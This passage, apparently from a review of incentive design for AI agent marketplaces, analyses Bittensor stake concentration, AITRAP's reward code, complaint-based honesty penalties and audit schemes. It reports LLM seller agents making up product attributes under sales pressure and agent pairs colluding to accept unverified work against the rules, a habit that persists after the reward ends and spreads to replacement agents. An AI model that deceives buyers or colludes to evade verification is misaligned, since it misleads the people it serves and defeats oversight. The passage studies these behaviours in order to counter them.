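Agreement with the majority is a particularly poor measure of quality if a few participants control the majority. Lui and Sun, who work at the decentralised-AI company FLock.io, analysed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering all 64 subnets then active. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of it. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may be needed to control a subnet. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

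The same study finds that stake predicts rewards much better than performance does. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.50 to 0.80 in most subnets, while that between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor pays for wealth more than for quality. The rules do tie validators' pay to their stake, but the conclusion is doubtful for miners, because a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its pay, which the paper reproduces. Miners that earn a lot may keep more tokens as stake, so the pay could be causing the stake.

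"Performance" here also means a trust score based on how closely validators agree, since the blockchain doesn't record whether a miner's work was any good. Lui and Sun suggest paying validators more for a high trust score to further discourage copying, but this would probably encourage it, because copiers choose their scores to maximise trust.

Another proposal is to ignore any stake above the 88th percentile. When Lui and Sun applied this cap to the old data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from between 1% and 2% to about 20%. But the cap applies to each wallet, so a large holder could get around it by splitting its tokens among several. The old data can't show how many holders would do this, because nobody had a reason to split when it was recorded. A subnet has at most 256 places, which would make splitting harder but not impossible.

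These figures may no longer describe the network. On 13 February 2025, the day after the data end, Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Gaspar estimates in *State of Bittensor* that, more than a year later, only about 20% of circulating TAO was staked to subnets. He owns the company that supplied the data and says he would benefit from greater interest in the network.

### An announced reward and the code behind it

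Bittensor's participants know how their rewards are set, but in AITRAP, an online arena that opened in October 2026, the announced reward differed from the one in the code. AI models in the arena earn credits by adding steps, called nodes, to shared chains of reasoning. The platform announced that extending a chain at a depth of four or more would earn ten times the usual reward. In *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, Lei and Lei (2026) reconstructed the actual rule from the code, the public records and a few test nodes.

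They found a usual reward of 100 credits, a bonus of 180 and a deferred reward of 5. The total of 285 is 2.85 times the usual reward. (The platform recorded the deferred 5 credits without paying them, so the agent actually received 2.8 times the usual amount.) An agent got the bonus only if it met four conditions:

- It had not already extended the same node.
- Nobody else had extended the node either.
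- The node was a "deepen" step at depth four or more, and another agent had written it.
- The node was its author's first "deepen" step under the node above it.

These conditions prevent an agent from collecting bonuses by replying to itself, but according to Lei and Lei they also block legitimate bonuses. Suppose agent A writes a node and then extends it. A gets no bonus, because it wrote the node. If agent B later extends the same node, B misses the 180-credit bonus because A extended it first. To fix this, Lei and Lei suggest paying the first agent other than the author to extend the node.

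That repair wouldn't stop an operator with two agents from writing with one and replying with the other. This is a real possibility on AITRAP, where a public disclosure led Lei and Lei to repeat some calculations with several agents counted as one.

An auditor can check an announcement like this one by working out from the code what each kind of action should earn, performing one of each, and comparing the credits with the promise. The tests should include actions that ought to earn nothing and actions that follow someone else's. Lei and Lei list four example nodes. The bonus appeared in the two where another agent replied first, but not in the two where the node's author did. None of the four shows a later agent losing its bonus, so that part of the finding depends mainly on their reading of the code.

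The headline figure is also uncertain because the paper gives two values for the usual reward. It lists 100 credits, but explains the bonus as nine times a usual reward of 20. With a usual reward of 20, an agent would get 20 + 180 = 200 credits, the tenfold payment that the platform announced. But the example nodes without a bonus earned 100 credits, which supports the higher value. Perhaps someone raised the usual reward from 20 to 100 and forgot to update the bonus, but Lei and Lei don't report this. Some nodes also met all four conditions and still earned no bonus, which Lei and Lei attribute to an unknown fifth condition.

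The first author created AITRAP and introduced the rule changes that the paper studies, so he should be able to settle both questions by checking the platform's code. He discloses his role and says he doesn't operate any of the 22 agents. He did, however, create the example nodes and three test nodes through one of them. The paper treats the gap between announcement and code as something outsiders discovered, and lists nine possible explanations without choosing one.

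The study supports even fewer conclusions about the effects of the rules. Between 19 and 25 October, the four most active agents' share of the platform's activity score fell from 97.2% to 49.4%. That week, the platform changed its tax on earnings. It also raised the rewards for several kinds of action and altered how some agents choose their actions, both in the same update. Any of these changes could have caused the fall. The authors didn't archive the platform's responses for the last four of their ten snapshots, so nobody can check those figures now. The finding about the bonus doesn't depend on these snapshots, and anyone with access to the code could confirm or correct it.

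## What happens when the incentive is changed

In the week when activity on AITRAP became less concentrated, the platform changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. An auditor learns more by changing only one thing. If self-trading stops when the bonus falls below the fee but continues in a copy of the market that keeps the old bonus, the bonus was probably the cause. If self-trading continues in both markets, either the diagnosis was wrong or something besides the current payoff is sustaining it.

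### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace can seldom check every claim its sellers make. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for a platform that sees only complaints. These are unreliable, because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. In each round, a seller's reputation r, between 0 and 1, recovers slightly and then falls by

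c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the seller's complaint rate and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ forgives ordinary mistakes. In the main simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain and τ is 7.5%. The platform estimates the 5% from the lowest complaint rates in the market, which works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

With λ at 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for a seller with none. It is larger because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so its lies draw fewer complaints. The platform can't measure this effect, since it never learns which buyers a seller misled. Yang and colleagues therefore assumed its size and calculated λ from that. A grid search in their simulation gave similar values, which checks the calculation but not the assumed size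 of the effect.

The rule was tested in markets of 30 sellers, with four models from 2025 or earlier writing listings for products from real catalogues. Telling the sellers to be honest had not worked. When they were under pressure to win sales, 43% to 93% of the attributes they added were false, depending on the model and the wording.

The study compared the full rule with six alternatives: no penalty, a flat penalty, the new rule without its threshold, and three standard ways of tracking reputation. With all four models, the full rule gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers. It was also the only penalty under which honest sellers lost no sales. They lost 9% under the flat penalty, 11% under the version without a threshold, and 4% under each of the three standard methods.

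This protection would be weaker for small sellers. One mistaken complaint in ten sales is a 10% complaint rate, which is over the threshold. If each satisfied buyer has a 5% chance of complaining, about 40% of honest sellers with ten sales would get at least one complaint.

### Lost sales or written instructions

The penalty protects buyers even if no seller becomes more honest, because a liar with a low rating sells less. Yang and colleagues compared four conditions to find out whether the penalty also changes what sellers write.

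| Penalty | Note added to the seller's prompt | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Neutral advice to review its work | Within 4 points of the baseline |
| Yes | The same neutral advice | About the same as with the advice alone |
| Yes | Blames the seller's last change for lost sales | 17 to 62 points lower than with the advice alone |

The results don't fully support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that sellers restrain themselves out of self-interest once lying loses them sales. Sellers with a penalty and neutral advice kept lying, even though they lost sales and could see their ratings fall. Sellers improved only with the note blaming their last change. That note has no mention of honesty, but it includes an instruction to reverse the change.

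No group received that note without the penalty, so it's unclear whether the text alone would have made sellers as honest or whether it worked only together with a real loss. Describing the incentive isn't enough, because sellers who were told in every round that false claims would lower their reputation still made up about half of the claims they added. The note's role matters to a platform that sets the penalty but doesn't write its sellers' prompts, because an operator could delete the note.

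### A habit that outlives its reward

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied a different kind of misconduct in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two agents each complete a task, exchange short messages, and accept or reject each other's work. Each agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log, but the log is too long to send, so the rules require both to reject. The reward depends on whether a verdict matches the true quality of the work. Cahyono (2026) reports in *Sticky Collusion* that both agents came to accept unverified work in 94% of runs across ten models.

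*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If the other agent's work is right 87% of the time and a correct verdict earns 10 points, accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.3. This is collusion in a looser sense than price-fixing, since accepting benefits the agent regardless of what the other does, and nobody has to punish a defector.

A fine for accepting faulty work needs to grow as the agents improve. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra k. If the work is right with probability p, rejecting pays better only when

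k > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.87, k has to exceed about 11, and at p = 0.95 it has to exceed 36.

Cahyono tested what happens when the incentive changes after the habit has formed. He let pairs of agents play until there had been two episodes in which both accepted, then saved their histories. He resumed play from copies of each history, changing one thing in each copy, much as Tran and Yu did with pricing markets. He used 15 pairs for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

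| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point fine, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point fine, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the habit but not to maintain it.

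The unexplained fine shows that auditing a rule by calculation alone can mislead. With the fine, accepting without the log earns 10p − 10 points on average, which is never above zero, while rejecting earns 10(1 − p), which is never below zero. By this calculation, the repaired rule leaves no incentive to accept without the log, yet most pairs continued to collude. They had only four episodes to learn from the lower scores. Naming the violation greatly reduced collusion in GPT-6-Luna but had much less effect on the other two models.

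Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, in the order of the table. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept unverified work too. Gemini pairs colluded within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh. If a marketplace bans one member of a colluding pair but leaves the reward in place, the other member may therefore train the replacement by example, or at least start colluding again as soon as the replacement has learned from the reward.

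Waiting may not end collusion after the reward stops. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, collusion was as common in the sixth to tenth episodes after the reward stopped as in the first five. When the agents could remember only their last five episodes, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Deleting part of the memory is less reliable. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding, but DeepSeek pairs still colluded in every episode.

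These rates come from one game and only from pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so they may overstate how persistent collusion is. In a second pilot, with database searches instead of code checks, telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had stopped nearly ended their collusion. The agents also did not try to hide their collusion. When an auditor asked colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether the log had arrived, they truthfully answered no all 60 times.

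### Repairing the rule or the agents

Apart from wiping memory, Cahyono's most successful repair was to make the rule possible to follow by removing the message limit and telling the agents that they could now send complete logs. When he planted faults in one agent's work, the colluding partners accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases. This supports the diagnosis that agents began accepting summaries because they could not receive the real evidence.

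It doesn't show that they would insist on the evidence when the work looks sound. In a version of the game where logs fit from the start, Luo and colleagues found that an untrained open model, Qwen3.6-27B, accepted work without a complete verbatim log in 47.5% of its verdicts. Under a more lenient check that ignored formatting, the figure was still 35%.

Luo and colleagues retrained this model instead of changing the game. The reward subtracts 1 point for accepting without the log and gives 0 for rejecting without it. Once the log arrives, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The payoff no longer depends on how often the other agent is right. On ten task sequences kept out of training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in their performance on their own tasks.

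The trained agent also accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts when paired with an untrained partner. But that partner wasn't learning how to win approval, so an opponent trained for profit, like those used against bargaining agents, would be a harder test. The game's own reward still favours accepting without the log, so an operator who cares only about points would do better with the untrained model.

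### Auditors who respond to rewards

The earlier inspection condition treats the chance of detection as fixed. If the auditor is itself a learning agent, it will check less when it seldom finds anything. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that can cut corners and an auditor that decides whether to check. At the only equilibrium in their main case,

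honest share = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

audit rate = gain from cutting corners / loss from failing an audit

where the loss is the difference in the solver's reward between passing and failing.

Suppose a catch earns the auditor 9 credits, while an audit and a false alarm each cost 1. The solver is then honest 80% of the time. If cutting corners gains the solver 2 credits and failing an audit loses it 10, the auditor checks 20% of the work. Doubling the loss to 20 halves the audit rate to 10% and leaves honesty at 80%. Raising the catch reward to 19, with the loss still at 10, brings honesty to 90%. However, an operator who runs both agents could then gain 8 credits by planting an error, because it would lose 10 as the solver, spend 1 on the audit and collect 19 for the catch.

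The equilibrium is also unstable for agents that learn. As the solver improves, the auditor stops checking, and the solver starts cutting corners again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed the rewards during training. They trained two copies of a small coding model, one to write programs or decline to, and the other to write tests that might expose an error. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well the results matched the designer's priorities.

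Wrong programs fell from 62% of all samples to 29%. They ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, or with the solver trained alone. On a separate benchmark, the controller's model submitted wrong programs on 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for the simpler fixed reward. However, it also declined more tasks and solved fewer. On the designer's own measure, it scored below the model with no extra training.

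Agarwal and colleagues ran each method once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap. Their main comparison also lacks a controller that switches rewards at random. Without one, it is hard to tell whether their controller chose rewards well or frequent changes alone kept the agents from settling into bad behavior.

### Simulated random audits

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, combine audits with deposits and reputation. Their simulated agents sell computing work and can save money by not doing it properly. The earlier inspection condition determines the required deposit, with the lost payment counted as part of the fine. If an agent saves a typical 48% of the payment and reliable audits cover one job in ten, the deposit has to be 3.8 times the payment, before counting any loss of reputation.

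In a simulation of 100 learning agents over 500 rounds, 1.2% of choices were honest when nobody checked. With deposits and audits of 10% of jobs, 89.1% were honest, and adding reputation raised this to 95.7%. Auditing every job gave 98.8%, which is about the highest possible because the agents always made at least 2% of their choices at random.

Shi and colleagues also report that when audits cover less than 5% of jobs, none of the deposits they tried was large enough to make honesty the better choice in 99% of simulated cases. They tried deposits only up to 15 times the payment. Under the inspection condition, a large enough deposit would make honesty the better choice at any audit rate above zero, though few sellers could afford it.

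The simulated agents learn directly from payoffs and choose only between honest work and cheating. The results therefore show that the proposed payments can teach such agents to be honest, but not that language models would respond the same way. Cahyono's unexplained fine suggests that some wouldn't, at least not quickly. The simulated agents also couldn't learn to predict which jobs the auditor would check.

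### How to test a repair

To test a lower bonus for top ratings, an auditor could copy a simulated market several times, including every agent's memory, then keep the old bonus of 5 credits in some copies and lower it to 1 in the others. Suppose self-trades made up 40% of all trades before the change, and later make up 30% with the old bonus and 10% with the new one. The effect of the lower bonus is the 20-percentage-point difference between the two groups. A before-and-after comparison would overstate it as 30 points, because it would include the 10-point fall that also happened with the old bonus.

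The auditor can run more copies to find out why the agents changed. It would announce the lower bonus in some copies, lower it silently in others, and in a third group announce the cut but keep the old bonus. *Paying for Honesty* lacks this kind of comparison. In a simulation, the false announcement harms nobody. If it reduces self-trading as much as the real cut does, the agents are responding to the words, and operators who rewrite their prompts could bring the problem back. Wiping the agents' memories in another group would show how much of the remaining self-trading is habit.

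The auditor also has to measure harm to honest agents, such as lost sales and wrongful fines, because a repair that made everyone stop trading would also eliminate self-trading.

These tests use the agents that were in the market before the change. The new rule may leave other exploits open, such as buying fake ratings to win real jobs, so the auditor should also train a new adversary solely to maximize profit under the new rule. As a control, the auditor can train another adversary for the same length of time under the old rule, where it should rediscover self-trading.

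The complaint-based penalty can give sellers a new incentive to keep complaints just below its threshold. When Yang and colleagues told seller models to do this, the models made too many false claims and lost reputation. A perfectly calculated version of the strategy would mislead only about 2% of buyers in the main simulation. But the tests don't cover sellers that build a good reputation, lie heavily for a short time and abandon the account, or rivals that file false complaints. An honest seller with 1,000 sales and 50 mistaken complaints would cross the threshold after only 26 more complaints, and the penalty would be most severe if the seller had a perfect reputation.

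Agents can adapt to the audit as well as to the rule. If the platform fines agents whenever a log is missing, they may learn to send and receive logs that nobody reads. The auditor should run a second test that doesn't affect the agents' reward, such as occasionally planting faults, and change it often enough that agents can't learn to recognise it.

A live market can't be copied, but the platform can introduce the new rule in randomly chosen product categories and leave the others as controls. Splitting the sellers within one category would work less well, because they compete for the same buyers. An operator active in several categories may move its fake trades to one that still has the old bonus, which would make the new rule look more effective than it is. The auditor can check for this by following operators across categories, as far as their accounts can be linked, and looking for a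 rise in self-trading where the rule hasn't changed.
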